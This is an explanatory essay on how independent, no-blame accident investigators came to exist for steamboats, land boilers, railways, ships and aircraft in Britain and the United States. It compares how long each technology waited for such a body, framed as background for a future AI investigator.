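# How long new technologies waited for independent accident investigators, and what AI would need

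## What a no-blame investigation is and how to date its arrival

When a train derails or an airliner crashes, many countries send investigators who do not work for the police, the company or the agency that wrote the safety rules. They try to find out why the accident happened and how to prevent the next one, and they leave others to decide who was at fault. In the United States they work for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and on British railways for the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB). Some industries waited more than a century for such a body, and some still have none. The question now is how long artificial intelligence will wait for one.

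A *no-blame investigation* is an inquiry whose only purpose is to prevent recurrence, and it does not decide fault, liability or punishment. An *independent investigation body* is a permanent public body that conducts these inquiries and is separate from the police, the courts, the industry and the *regulator*, the authority that sets and enforces safety rules. A British order on air accidents makes prevention the "sole objective", following the international aviation rule. In its rules of procedure, the NTSB (2021) describes its investigations as "fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties", meaning that nobody in them is suing or prosecuting anybody else.

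The investigators publish a report on the causes and, usually, safety recommendations. Recipients usually must answer a recommendation but need not adopt it. Under the law that made the NTSB fully independent, for example, the US Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to reply in writing and must give detailed reasons for any refusal. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025) reports that recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations on which the board has closed its file.

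### One accident, six responses

Imagine a passenger train reaches a level crossing while the barriers are still up. It hits a van and kills the driver. The night before, a technician near the end of a long shift had swapped two wires while replacing a relay. The company had recently stopped sending a second person to check such work, and the regulator had approved the shorter procedure a year earlier.

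| Who responds | What they would ask | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator's enforcement staff | Did the company break a safety rule? | Advice, an order to improve, or a prosecution |
| A criminal or civil court | Did anyone commit an offence? Who owes the family compensation? | A verdict and sentence, or damages |
| A one-off public inquiry | Whatever its terms of reference cover | A public report, after which the inquiry disbands |
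| The company's internal reviewers | What should our own staff do differently? | An internal report, often private |
| The keepers of an incident database | What kind of failure was it, where and when? | One more record to count and compare |
| An independent investigation body | How could two swapped wires get past everyone who might have caught them? | A public report, with recommendations to the company, the regulator and perhaps the relay's maker |

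The public inquiry is the closest thing to a no-blame investigation. In Britain an inquiry under the *Inquiries Act 2005* has no power to determine civil or criminal liability, and the government's explanatory notes give its aims as restoring public confidence and preventing recurrence. The main difference is that inquiries are temporary. Somebody has to decide to hold each one, choose its members and set its limits, usually during a political row. The European Transport Safety Council, a non-profit organisation in Brussels, warns in *Independence in Investigation of Transport Accidents* (2019) that the circumstances in which an ad hoc committee is created are liable to influence its powers. Inquiries are also slow and expensive, so a single death at a level crossing would probably never get one. *How can specialist investigation agencies inform system-wide learning for patient safety?*,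 a study of England's hospital investigator, calls them impractical as a routine way of learning.

An internal review is much easier to start, and the people doing it know the workplace, but hospitals show its limits. Health authorities typically require hospitals to investigate their own most serious accidents. *Investigating the investigations* describes the usual method, root cause analysis, in which a team works back from the event to the conditions behind it. The method is supposed to look beyond individual error, but often it doesn't. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* found that a third of all recommendations amounted to reviewing an existing policy or educating staff, partly because reviewers often rely on interviews and documents alone and seldom watch how people do the job. At the level crossing, the equivalent would be a memo reminding technicians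 to label their wires. Official investigators still want to see internal reviews, and a company that joins an NTSB investigation as a party, lending its experts under the board's rules, must hand over the findings of any review it carries out because of the accident.

A database can show that crossings fail more often after night work, which no single investigation could establish, but nobody goes out to look at the relay. Investigations also cover far fewer incidents than a database can. According to RAIB's *Rail Accident Investigation Branch celebrates tenth anniversary* (2015), the branch received notice of around 4,000 incidents in its first ten years, sent people to the site about 500 times and completed just under 300 full investigations.

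### Why investigators leave blame to others

The technician knows better than anyone how the wires were swapped, and has the most to lose by explaining it. ETSC builds its case on this problem, drawing on the work of Pieter van Vollenhoven, a former chairman of the Dutch Safety Board. Investigators need everyone involved to speak freely, including about their own mistakes, but a criminal suspect has a right to stay silent and a civil defendant has financial reasons to say little. Van Vollenhoven (2001) had already argued in a lecture to ETSC, *Independent accident investigation*, that witnesses need statutory guarantees before they are free to tell the truth.

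British railways offer an example of such a guarantee. The Office of Rail and Road's *Memorandum of Understanding*, signed on 24 January 2020, is an agreement between RAIB, the British Transport Police and the rail regulator. Under it, RAIB's inspectors normally interview witnesses first, with nobody from the police or the regulator in the room. They may not pass on a witness statement unless the witness consents or a court orders it. The police and the regulator, however, may give their own statements to RAIB. These witness statements are *protected evidence*, material that the law keeps from publication or from use in court.

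The claim that protection makes people franker seems to rest mainly on the logic above and on investigators' experience. It is hard to test, because nobody can rerun an interview without the guarantee. A second justification, which does not depend on candour, is that protection makes it easier for the state to compel an explanation at all. RAIB's *Leaflet 01* (2012) lists among the inspectors' powers that they can require people to answer questions. That power would be difficult to reconcile with a suspect's right to silence if the answers went straight to a prosecutor.

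### Why the investigator is not the regulator

In the invented accident, the regulator had approved the procedure that let the mistake through. Its enforcement staff could establish whether the company followed the procedure, but would find it much more awkward to report that their own colleagues should never have approved it. ETSC notes that regulators' own procedures and earlier actions may generally come into question.

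After a few years' experience, American legislators also concluded that accident investigators should be separate from regulators. They had created the NTSB in 1966 as an independent agency but placed it inside the Department of Transportation, alongside the regulators whose work it would have to examine. The *Independent Safety Board Act of 1974* (1975) removed it from the department. Congress found that the board's work called for conclusions that might be "critical of or adverse to" a regulator or its officials, and that no federal agency could do this work properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other.

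Two recent cases suggest that the worry was realistic. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight because four bolts had been missing since the plane left the factory. The NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its workers, and named ineffective oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, as a contributing factor. A year later an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB listed the FAA first, faulting it for placing a helicopter route close to a runway approach, failing to review such routes regularly and failing to act on earlier recommendations about the risk of a collision. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* records that 33 of the resulting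 recommendations went to the FAA, and it is hard to imagine FAA staff writing that report about themselves.

Britain combined the two jobs on its railways for much longer. The Office of Rail and Road's *History of railway safety since 1978* describes an official Railway Inspectorate that both enforced the safety rules and investigated accidents. By the time the inspectorate was part of the Health and Safety Executive, the general workplace safety regulator, critics had noticed the conflict. Wikipedia's *Rail Accident Investigation Branch* gives their example: the executive might approve a track layout or signalling scheme, then have to investigate a crash in which that layout was a suspected cause.

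### The demand for accountability

Many people find it hard to accept a report that blames no one. The notes to the *Inquiries Act 2005* acknowledge a "strong feeling", especially after controversial events, that an inquiry should identify who is to blame. The van driver's family might reasonably ask why the one official document about his death does not say who was at fault.

The usual reply is that the courts can still do their work, in parallel and on their own evidence. After a British rail accident, RAIB, the police and the regulator all open investigations, because nobody yet knows the cause. RAIB normally leads at the scene, but the police probably will if serious crime evidently caused the accident. All three can generally have the wreckage, measurements and recorder data. Under the Crown Prosecution Service's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2008), an agreement between prosecutors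 and the British accident investigators for air, sea and rail, prosecutors who want protected material can apply to a court, where a judge weighs the benefit to justice against the harm to current and future safety investigations. The investigators may publish while a prosecution is pending, and they do not give opinions in court for either side. American rules also let other federal agencies investigate, provided they take no part in the NTSB's decision on probable cause.

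In South Korea, police and victims' families can pursue their own cases over an air crash without waiting for the safety board to blame anyone. On 29 December 2024 a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 crashed at Muan, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. The national air and rail accident board, which sits under the prime minister, is responsible for the safety investigation. Its new chairman, appointed in July 2026, promised to speed up the inquiry, by then about eighteen months old, and to strengthen the independence and fairness of investigations (정, *항공·철도사고조사위원회 위원장에 최기영 인하대 교수*, 2026). In August 2026 the police sought indictments of seven transport ministry officials (95.5 WSB, *South Korean police seek indictments of 7 transport ministry officials*, 2026). Families of 53 of the dead are suing Boeing in the United States, where they expect higher damages and hope that discovery, the compulsory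 exchange of evidence before trial, will bring out records on the aircraft's design and systems (The Korea Times, *Why Jeju Air crash victims' families are taking Boeing to US courts*, 2026).

The reply works less well for relatives who want the whole truth more than they want a conviction. The agreement with the British prosecutors states that the interests of a safety investigation may sometimes take precedence over those of a criminal one, and the family may never read what the technician told the inspectors. *Duties of Candour in Healthcare* raises this objection to protected "safe spaces" in hospitals. The case for them is that safer care for everybody outweighs one person's right to know everything, and the article argues that no evidence supports the assumptions behind it. Some of the article's evidence concerns ordinary incident reporting systems, which reviews have found do little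 for patient safety. Those systems are not quite the same as investigation by an independent body, so the benefit looks more unproven than disproved.

Even defenders of the separation accept that it has limits. ETSC suggests that investigators should tell prosecutors about a short list of very serious crimes, such as murder, terrorism and serious corruption, and not disclose any others.

### Four dates for measuring the delay

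How long a technology waited for an investigator depends on the start and end dates used, and there are two sensible choices for each.

- **Start, first public use:** the date when ordinary people, and not just inventors and their assistants, began to bear the risk.
- **Start, first widely noted death or disaster:** the date when the public and the government could hardly miss the danger. It may come years after first use, or on the same day.
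- **Stop, first official investigator:** the date when a government gave somebody the job of finding out why accidents happened, even if that person also enforced the rules.
- **Stop, first independent body:** the date when that job passed to a permanent organisation separate from the regulator.

Britain's railways waited either 10 or 175 years for accident investigators, depending on whether the investigators must be independent of the organisation that polices the railways. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in September 1830, and a locomotive fatally injured the politician William Huskisson on the opening day, so the two starting dates coincide. (Counting from the Stockton and Darlington Railway of 1825 would add five years to the wait from first use.) The government set up the Railway Inspectorate in 1840. For most of the time between then and 2005, the officials who investigated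 accidents belonged to the same organisation that policed the railways. RAIB began investigating in October 2005, after a head-on collision at Ladbroke Grove killed 31 people in 1999 and Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended an independent body.

The last of the four dates takes some judgement, because separation can come in steps. RAIB is formally part of the Department for Transport, but its chief inspector reports on accidents directly to the minister, and the rail regulator has no authority over its findings. The NTSB had a comparable position from 1967, as an independent agency within a department, and left that department only on 1 April 1975. If only complete separation counted, the American date would be 1975 and RAIB still would not qualify. It seems fairer to use the date when the investigator became independent of the regulator in practice, and to record full separation as an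 extra date where it came later.

None of the dates measures how good the investigations were. *Transparency independence and in depth with regard to safety*, a European study of road accident investigation, concluded that the independence of a body and its procedures does not determine the quality of its work. A regulator's inspector in the 1840s might have been excellent at finding causes, but he would still have had a conflict of interest when the cause was something his own office had approved.

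## Steam boilers, railways and ships

### Explosions on American rivers

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat on the Hudson in 1807. On 9 June 1816, a boiler on the *Washington* blew open during its trial run on the Ohio and scalded nearly all of the crew, several fatally. Over the next three decades, 185 steamboats exploded on western rivers and 45 in the rest of the country, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*.

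The first federal attempt to find out why steamboat boilers exploded made almost no progress. In February 1830 a boiler burst on the *Helen McGregor* at Memphis, killing perhaps sixty people, and Congress asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to report on how to prevent such accidents. He sent one investigator to the Atlantic coast and another to the Mississippi valley. Owners and officers told them that explosions were none of the government's business. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes a customs surveyor who repeatedly tried to collect boiler details from a steamboat in New York harbour in 1831 and found each time that the captain was absent or indisposed.

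Ingham had more success with the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science that had begun its own study of explosions. Alexander Dallas Bache, a University of Pennsylvania professor who led the institute's experiments, asked for about $1,500 to fund them, and this became the first federal grant for scientific research. His team built a small glass boiler to watch the water inside and a larger one of iron, and blew up others in an abandoned quarry.

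The team disproved several popular theories about why boilers exploded. They found that water did not break down into hydrogen inside a hot boiler and then explode. Injecting cold water into very hot steam lowered the pressure, and adding more water lowered it further, although one respected engineer had argued that the water would flash into a burst of pressure. The team also burst a boiler by raising the pressure slowly, while river men believed that only a sudden jump could do so. They also showed that repeated heating and cooling weakened any metal that the water did not cover.

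That last finding fitted the pattern on the rivers, where most boats exploded at or near a landing. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, explain why. The pump that fed the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat did. While the crew kept the fires burning to save time, the water level dropped and the exposed iron overheated. Pumps that worked while the boat stood still came into wide use only in the years before 1852.

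The Institute sent its reports to the House of Representatives in 1836 and 1837, but few people on the rivers read them. Outside the Institute's own journal, 500 copies of the report on explosions were printed. A decade later people were still arguing about what made boilers explode, and in 1849 the Commissioner of Patents included long extracts in his own report and printed 10,000 copies. The experiments also showed only what could burst a boiler, so someone still had to investigate each explosion to find its cause.

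### Two American laws

On 25 April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed at least 150 people. Ten weeks later Congress passed *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives* of steamboat passengers, the first federal safety regulation. Much of it set rules for equipment, such as signal lights at night and, at sea and on the larger lakes, fire hoses and spare boats. It also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner showed otherwise, and any crew member whose carelessness caused a death faced up to ten years' hard labour for manslaughter. Owners had to have their boilers inspected every six months, but they paid the inspector themselves, at $5 a time, and Congress prescribed no test. Nobody had a duty to investigate an explosion. The law gave survivors a strong reason to keep quiet, though in practice few people sued, partly because many owners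 had no money to pay damages.

Explosions continued. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* counts seven, with more than 700 deaths, in the eight months before Congress passed a new law on 30 August 1852. The law put nine supervising inspectors over local boards, each with one expert on hulls and one on boilers. The inspectors had to test every passenger steamer's boilers once a year by filling them with water at one and a half times the working pressure. They also licensed engineers and pilots, and they could investigate, summon witnesses and question them on oath.

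This gave American steamboats their first official investigators with real powers, but the same men also certified the boats and licensed their engineers. To certify a steamer, two inspectors had to swear to their "deliberate conviction" that she could run without danger to life. If her boiler burst a month later, they might be the ones asking whether her engineer was to blame. The law directed them to examine how engineers and pilots had done their duties, and to suspend or revoke the licence of anyone who had put lives in peril. A supervising inspector who suspected that the inspectors themselves had failed in their duties had to tell the Treasury Secretary, who could dismiss them. The threat of dismissal helped to discipline inspectors, but it also gave them a good reason to find fault with the engineer when a boiler burst. In July 1853, Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* reminded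 the new officials that the public would now hold them responsible for accidents.

The law still seems to have saved many lives. The Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M Is the Latest in a Series of Marine Regulatory Systems* (2018) reports that steamboat deaths over the next eight years fell to 65% of their earlier total. In "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966), the historian John G. Burke described an unregulated industry that failed and a government that gradually learned to step in, prodded by scientists and public anger. Langlois and colleagues dispute that the unregulated industry failed. They divided explosions on the western rivers by the distance people travelled, and found that the rate had been falling since the 1820s as equipment and management improved.

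The 1852 law still looks effective in their own figures. The rate fell from 7.9 explosions per billion person-miles in 1852 to 2.2 in 1853, compared with the 9.5 predicted from the earlier trend. The 1838 law had no measurable effect. They give most of the credit to the compulsory pressure tests, and suggest that the government's research may have mattered more in the end than its rules. This evidence can't separate the effect of investigating accidents from that of testing boilers, because both began together.

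### British boilers: inquiries without inspection

Parliament did nearly the reverse for boilers on land. In 1882 it arranged for officials to investigate explosions, but left inspection to voluntary associations of boiler owners. Before then, an MP said in a debate on 22 February 1882, recorded in Hansard, there was no inquiry unless somebody had died. The bill was partly meant to push owners to join the associations.

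Under the *Boiler Explosions Act 1882*, the owner or user had to notify the Board of Trade, the government's commerce department, within 24 hours of an explosion. The Board could then send one or more "competent and independent" engineers, who could enter the premises, demand documents and question people on oath. In serious cases, it could order a formal investigation in open court, before at least one engineer and one lawyer. The Board had to publish a report either way. But the court could order anyone it had summoned to pay the costs of the inquiry, including the investigators' fees.

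For years nobody used that clause. By August 1889 the Board had held 336 preliminary inquiries and one formal investigation, and an MP asked why no one had paid. According to Hansard, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the minister responsible, replied that many of the inquiries had shown that blame could be attached, but the Board had taken those cases no further because it "considered that the main object had been attained by discovering the cause". This is close to the modern argument for no-blame investigation, though his statute did not require him to make it. He also promised to consider stricter enforcement, and the practice did change. A later *Report to Board of Trade* by Moggridge, an assistant secretary there, covers four formal investigations. In three, the courts blamed people connected with the boilers and ordered them to pay a total of £780.

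The 1882 engineers had an advantage over the American inspectors because the government had not certified most of the boilers the engineers examined. That advantage shrank in 1890, when Parliament extended the law to explosions on British ships, including steamers with a Board of Trade certificate.

### Railway inspectors and the power of print

William Huskisson died in 1830 after the locomotive *Rocket* struck him at Parkside. His train had stopped for water, and he and other guests had climbed down to stretch their legs when *Rocket* approached on the next line. A coroner's jury called the death an accident, and no official was responsible for investigating why passengers could walk between running trains.

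The Railway Inspectorate of 1840 had very little power at first. The LMS Society, a railway history group, notes that companies had to notify the Board of Trade of accidents, but the inspectors' main task was to examine new lines before they opened. They investigated accidents anyway, relying on the companies to co-operate. ORR's *175 years making Britain's railways safer* dates their formal powers to investigate to 1871. If the railways' wait is measured to that year instead of 1840, it lasted 41 years rather than 10.

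The *Regulation of Railways Act 1871* let an inspector enter any railway, summon its staff and demand its papers. Companies had to report every accident that killed or injured anyone, and every collision or derailment of a passenger train, even if nobody was hurt. For serious accidents, the Board of Trade could order a formal investigation in open court. But the Act gave inspectors no "powers of interference in the affairs of any company", so an inspector who found that a missing signal had caused deaths could not order the company to install one.

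The inspector could make his views public because the Board had to publish every accident report. Newspapers, MPs and shareholders could read what he thought the company should have done. If the company ignored him and had a similar accident, he could point out in the next report that he had warned it. Passengers suing for damages could also read the reports. In the United States, by contrast, Congress kept railways' accident reports out of such suits in 1910. Parliament liked publicity enough to extend it, making companies file returns on their signalling in 1873 and on their brakes in 1878 so that anyone could see which companies were lagging.

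The inspectors spent decades asking for three safeguards. One was block working, which keeps a second train out of a stretch of line until the first has left it. Many companies instead waited a few minutes between trains. Another was interlocking, which physically prevents a signalman from setting signals and points in conflict. The third was a continuous brake that worked on every carriage and came on by itself if the train broke apart. Companies objected to the expense, and some argued that mechanical safeguards would make their staff careless. Their more respectable objection, which the Board of Trade long accepted, was that if officials dictated the equipment, responsibility for safety would pass from the railway to the state.

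Publicity worked fairly well on the big English companies, most of which had adopted block working and interlocking by the late 1880s, but others held out. On 12 June 1889 a crowded Sunday-school excursion train stalled on a hill outside Armagh, in the north of Ireland. The crew decided to take the front half on and come back for the rest. The train's brake worked only while connected to the engine, so uncoupling released it on the rear carriages, which rolled back down the hill and hit the next train. That train had left Armagh after a set interval, and its driver had no warning that the line was blocked. About 80 people died, many of them children.

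The Board of Trade had made this recommendation twelve years earlier, in an 1877 circular asking companies for brakes that applied themselves in an accident. Parliament now took eleven weeks to pass the Regulation of Railways Act 1889, which allowed the Board to order all three measures on passenger lines.

### When the inspector has approved the railway

The new powers made the inspectors more useful, but also made their investigations more awkward, because they were now more likely to have to examine their own decisions. This problem had already arisen ten years before Armagh. In February 1878 Major-General Charles Hutchinson of the inspectorate examined the new Tay Bridge in Scotland and passed it as fit for passenger trains. It collapsed in a gale on 28 December 1879 as a train was crossing, and everyone aboard was killed. The Board ordered a formal investigation under the 1871 law, and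 one of its three members was William Yolland, the chief inspector of railways, whose department had approved the bridge. Henry Rothery, who normally presided over shipwreck inquiries, wrote a separate report that held the designer mainly responsible, which Yolland and the third member declined to join.

The arrangement nevertheless lasted for more than a century. Inspectors investigated thousands of accidents, and many of their reports were very good. On 5 October 1999 a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and hit a high-speed train head-on. The crash killed 31 people and injured more than 400, according to ORR's *Ladbroke Grove* (2024). Drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years.

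Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who held the public inquiry, had to examine the inspectorate as well as the companies. He found that the inspectorate had been understaffed, had trusted the companies too much and had not pursued problems vigorously enough. Its parent body, the Health and Safety Executive, had opened its own investigation after the crash but was badly placed to reach those conclusions. The executive also brought prosecutions, which gave witnesses a reason to be guarded with it. In 2004 a court fined Thames Trains, which ran the commuter train, £2 million in a case the executive had brought.

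In the second part of his report, in September 2001, Cullen recommended a separate investigator. Parliament created RAIB in the Railways and Transport Safety Act 2003 to improve safety and prevent accidents. The Act forbids RAIB to consider or determine blame or liability, but it may report a cause even if readers are likely to infer blame from it. The European Union made independent rail investigators compulsory for its members in 2004. RAIB, which described itself in its first annual report as having no predecessor to build on, began work on 17 October 2005, six years after the crash and four after Cullen's recommendation.

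Like an inspector in 1871, RAIB cannot order a company to change. It addresses most recommendations to the rail regulator, which must make sure that companies consider them and then report back on what the companies did. RAIB's *Two decades of improving railway safety* (2025) lists 777 deployments, 427 published reports and 1,891 recommendations up to October 2025, or between four and five recommendations per report. RAIB also issued 52 urgent safety notices about dangers that could not wait for the full report.

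RAIB's investigation of the Croydon tram accident shows why it helps to keep the investigator separate from the regulator. In November 2016 a tram took a sharp bend at Sandilands far too fast and overturned, killing seven passengers. RAIB recommended automatic braking, a new national body to set tram safety standards, and a review by the regulator of how it supervised tramways. The Victorian inspectors could have recommended automatic braking, but to recommend the review they would have had to criticise their own office.

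### Ships

British ships reached the same arrangement sixteen years before the railways, by a similar route. In 1817 a boiler explosion on a steam packet at Norwich killed several passengers and led to a parliamentary committee. From 1846 steamship owners had to report serious accidents to the Board of Trade, which could send an inspector. The Merchant Shipping Act 1854 set up formal wreck inquiries, which could end with a captain or mate losing his certificate as punishment.

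The Board also wrote the rules for ships. When the *Titanic* sank in 1912, she carried more lifeboats than the Board required but far too few for the people aboard, because the required number stopped increasing with ship size at 10,000 tons and she was over 46,000. The official inquiry, which the Board had requested, therefore examined the Board's own rules among other subjects.

On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. Captains had earlier asked the company for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, but managers refused. The formal investigation severely criticised the company and suspended the certificates of the captain and the chief officer. At that time the Department of Transport's marine surveyors both inspected ships and investigated most accidents.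 In 1989 the government moved accident investigation to a new Marine Accident Investigation Branch, whose inspectors do not decide blame. When Cullen asked for an equivalent body for the railways, he could point to that branch and its older counterpart for aircraft.

### The waits compared

| Technology | First public use | First widely noted death or disaster | First official investigator | First independent body |
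|---|---|---|---|---|
| American steamboats | 1807 | 1816 | 1852: 45 years after first use, 36 after the first disaster | 1967: 160 and 151 years |
| British boilers on land | No clear date | 1803 | 1882: 79 years after the first disaster | None |
| British railways | 1830 | 1830 | 1840: 10 years (41 to the formal powers of 1871) | 2005: 175 years |
| British steamships | 1812 | 1817 | 1846: 34 and 29 years | 1989: 177 and 172 years |

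A few of these dates are debatable. The 1803 date for land boilers marks the explosion of a high-pressure pumping engine at Greenwich, which killed four men, but steam engines had been in use for ninety years by then. The 1967 date for American steamboats is generous. The NTSB took on marine accidents that year, but the Coast Guard still investigates most of them. The Coast Guard inherited the steamboat inspectors' duties in the 1940s, and it still inspects the vessels and licenses their crews.

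## Aircraft

Orville Wright made the first powered flight on 17 December 1903. By 1915 Britain had an official air accident investigator, four years before its first regular passenger flights. The United States had one from 1926, but took another half-century to settle where in the government the role belonged.

### Britain's early start

Charles Rolls, a founder of Rolls-Royce, became the first Briton to die in a powered aeroplane crash when the tail of his machine broke at a Bournemouth air display on 12 July 1910. A coroner held an inquest, but no official was responsible for investigating why aircraft failed.

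In 1912 the Royal Aero Club, a private association that issued pilots' certificates, formed a committee to investigate accidents. Its first report covered a monoplane crash at Brooklands on 13 May that year, which killed the pilot, E. V. B. Fisher, and his passenger. The committee blamed Fisher for the way he had turned. The committee could not make anyone give evidence, and it had a slight conflict of interest, like a regulator's, because the club certified pilots.

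In September 1912, two army monoplanes crashed within a week, killing four officers. The War Office banned its pilots from flying monoplanes before it knew what had caused the crashes. A committee of experts then investigated and found that having a single pair of wings was not the cause. The army lifted the ban in 1913.

In 1915 the Royal Flying Corps, the army's air arm, appointed Captain George Cockburn as its inspector of accidents. He reported directly to the Director-General of Military Aeronautics at the War Office, not to the commander of the squadron that had lost the aircraft.

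The army probably moved so early because it owned the aircraft and employed the pilot, so it bore most of the loss from a crash itself. A railway company could leave much of the loss with its passengers, and had good reason to keep quiet while they sued. If a wing failed on one army aircraft, hundreds of the same type might have the same weakness, and other pilots would be flying them the next morning. The army could also order soldiers to guard the wreck and witnesses to answer questions, powers that railway inspectors did not get until 1871. Cockburn was still not independent in the modern sense, since the War Office had chosen many of the aircraft whose failures he examined.

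After the war the new Air Ministry took over the work and extended it to civil flying. The Air Navigation Act 1920 allowed it to make rules for civil accidents, and the regulations of 1922 set up a two-stage system much like the one for ships. An inspector investigated first, and the minister could then order a public inquiry. He first did so after an Imperial Airways airliner crashed after taking off from Croydon on 24 December 1924, killing all eight people aboard.

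The inspectors worked for decades inside ministries that also licensed pilots and airlines. They became separate from the regulator in 1972, when the new Civil Aviation Authority took over safety regulation and they stayed in the government department. They now form the Air Accidents Investigation Branch of the Department for Transport.

### America's five attempts

In the United States, the Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the Commerce Department to investigate the causes of air accidents. The department also licensed pilots, certified aircraft, ran the radio beacons that pilots steered by, and had a duty to promote the industry. For several years it generally kept its findings on individual crashes private. It could not summon witnesses until 1934, when Congress gave it that power and required it to publish the probable cause of fatal accidents.

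On 6 May 1935 a Transcontinental & Western Air (TWA) airliner ran low on fuel in fog and hit the ground in Missouri. Five people died, including Bronson Cutting, a senator from New Mexico. The Commerce Department's investigators found that the airline had broken several rules and that forecasters had failed to predict the weather. TWA answered that the government's own navigation aids had been faulty. The department was therefore judging a dispute to which it was a party, and the Senate set up a committee under Royal Copeland of New York to investigate. It harshly criticized the department's upkeep of the airways.

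Congress responded with the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, which created a three-member Air Safety Board to investigate accidents and recommend changes. One member had to be an active airline pilot. The board sat within the new Civil Aeronautics Authority but did not take orders from it, which made it the first American accident investigator of the modern, independent kind. Its members quarrelled, and President Franklin Roosevelt abolished it after two years, on 30 June 1940, as part of a wider reorganisation and over the protests of the pilots' union. On 31 August, after the airlines had gone more than a year without a fatal crash, an airliner came down in a storm at Lovettsville, Virginia, killing 25 people. The dead again included a senator, Ernest Lundeen of Minnesota.

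When a collision over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people in 1956, accident investigators worked for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also wrote the safety rules and controlled the airlines' routes and fares. Two years later, Congress moved rule-making to a new Federal Aviation Agency. The board continued to investigate accidents, but it passed many light-aircraft cases to the agency and still had a stake in the airlines' business through its control of routes and fares.

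The NTSB took over in 1967. According to the NTSB, Congress expected a single organisation covering every kind of transport to do more for safety than separate agencies could. But the department it belonged to could ignore its recommendations. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed. The crew landed safely. The NTSB urged the aviation regulator to require a better lock and vents in the floor, but the regulator's chief accepted the manufacturer's promise to make changes voluntarily. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on another DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died.

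The 1974 Act that separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation would not have let the board force the regulator to fix that door either, though the department would have had to give reasons for refusing. The Act also let the board evaluate how well other government agencies were protecting the public, a power listed in the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The board still cannot regulate anyone or bring enforcement cases.

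| Country | First regular passenger service | First widely noted death | First official investigator | First independent body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1919 | 1910 | 1915: four years before the first service, 5 after the first death | 1972: 53 and 62 years |
| United States | 1914 | 1908 | 1926: 12 and 18 years | 1967: 53 and 59 years |

The American death is that of Thomas Selfridge, an army lieutenant flying as Orville Wright's passenger. Counting the short-lived Air Safety Board as independent would cut the last American figures to 24 and 30 years. Another possible date for independence is 1958, when the investigators stopped working for the people who wrote the safety rules, although their employer still regulated the airlines.

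### Annex 13 and the missing reports

An airliner may crash in one country, belong to an airline from another and have been built in a third. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, required the country where a foreign aircraft crashed to hold an inquiry if anyone was killed or seriously injured. In 1951 the International Civil Aviation Organization, which administers the treaty, adopted detailed rules for these inquiries as Annex 13.

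Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the country where an accident happened must notify the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft. Each of them may send a representative with technical advisers, which is how NTSB staff and Boeing engineers work on crashes abroad. The investigating country should issue a preliminary report within about thirty days. It must then send its draft final report to the other countries for comment and publish the final version, if possible within a year of the accident. If it misses that date, it should make a public statement on each anniversary. The annex did not originally require an independent investigator. An amendment that took effect in 2016 requires countries to set up an investigation authority separate from the aviation regulator.

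Many countries don't comply. Countries publish final reports on only about half of the accidents they investigate under the annex, according to an official of the airlines' trade association quoted in Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026). China has published no final report on the China Eastern crash of 2022. As of November 2026, India hadn't published its final report on the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people.

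The head of the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit group, told the same reporter that countries usually say they lack enough expert staff. Some cases are also politically awkward because investigators suspect that somebody brought the aircraft down deliberately. The international organisation can audit a country's arrangements, but it cannot write the report itself or punish a government that withholds one. Representatives from other countries generally cannot publish what they learned without the investigating country's consent, so that country can keep findings it dislikes from the public.

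### How flight recorders became compulsory

Early investigators had to work mostly from wreckage and witnesses. In January 1954 a Comet, a British model that was the first jet airliner, broke up near the Italian island of Elba. The Royal Navy dredged up the pieces, and engineers at Farnborough put another Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside until the metal split. The investigation was enormously expensive, and a second Comet crashed in April before the engineers found that the cause was fatigue cracking.

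In 1941 the US Civil Aeronautics Board issued a rule requiring flight recorders, but it withdrew the rule in 1944 because airlines could not keep the devices working in wartime. It tried again in 1947 and gave up the next year because no manufacturer could supply a reliable recorder. A lasting rule came in 1957, giving airlines until July 1958 to fit recorders to large aircraft that flew above 25,000 feet. These early recorders scratched altitude, airspeed, heading, vertical acceleration and time onto metal foil. From the foil, investigators could tell that an aircraft had dived, but often not why.

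The idea of recording cockpit conversation came from David Warren, an Australian government scientist who had worked on the Comet crashes. He built a prototype that stored four hours of speech and instrument readings on steel wire. Australian officials showed little interest until an airliner crashed at Mackay, Queensland, in June 1960, killing 29 people, and the judge leading the inquiry recommended recorders. Australia became the first country to require them in the cockpit. The United States followed with a rule in 1964 that set deadlines for airlines in 1966 and 1967.

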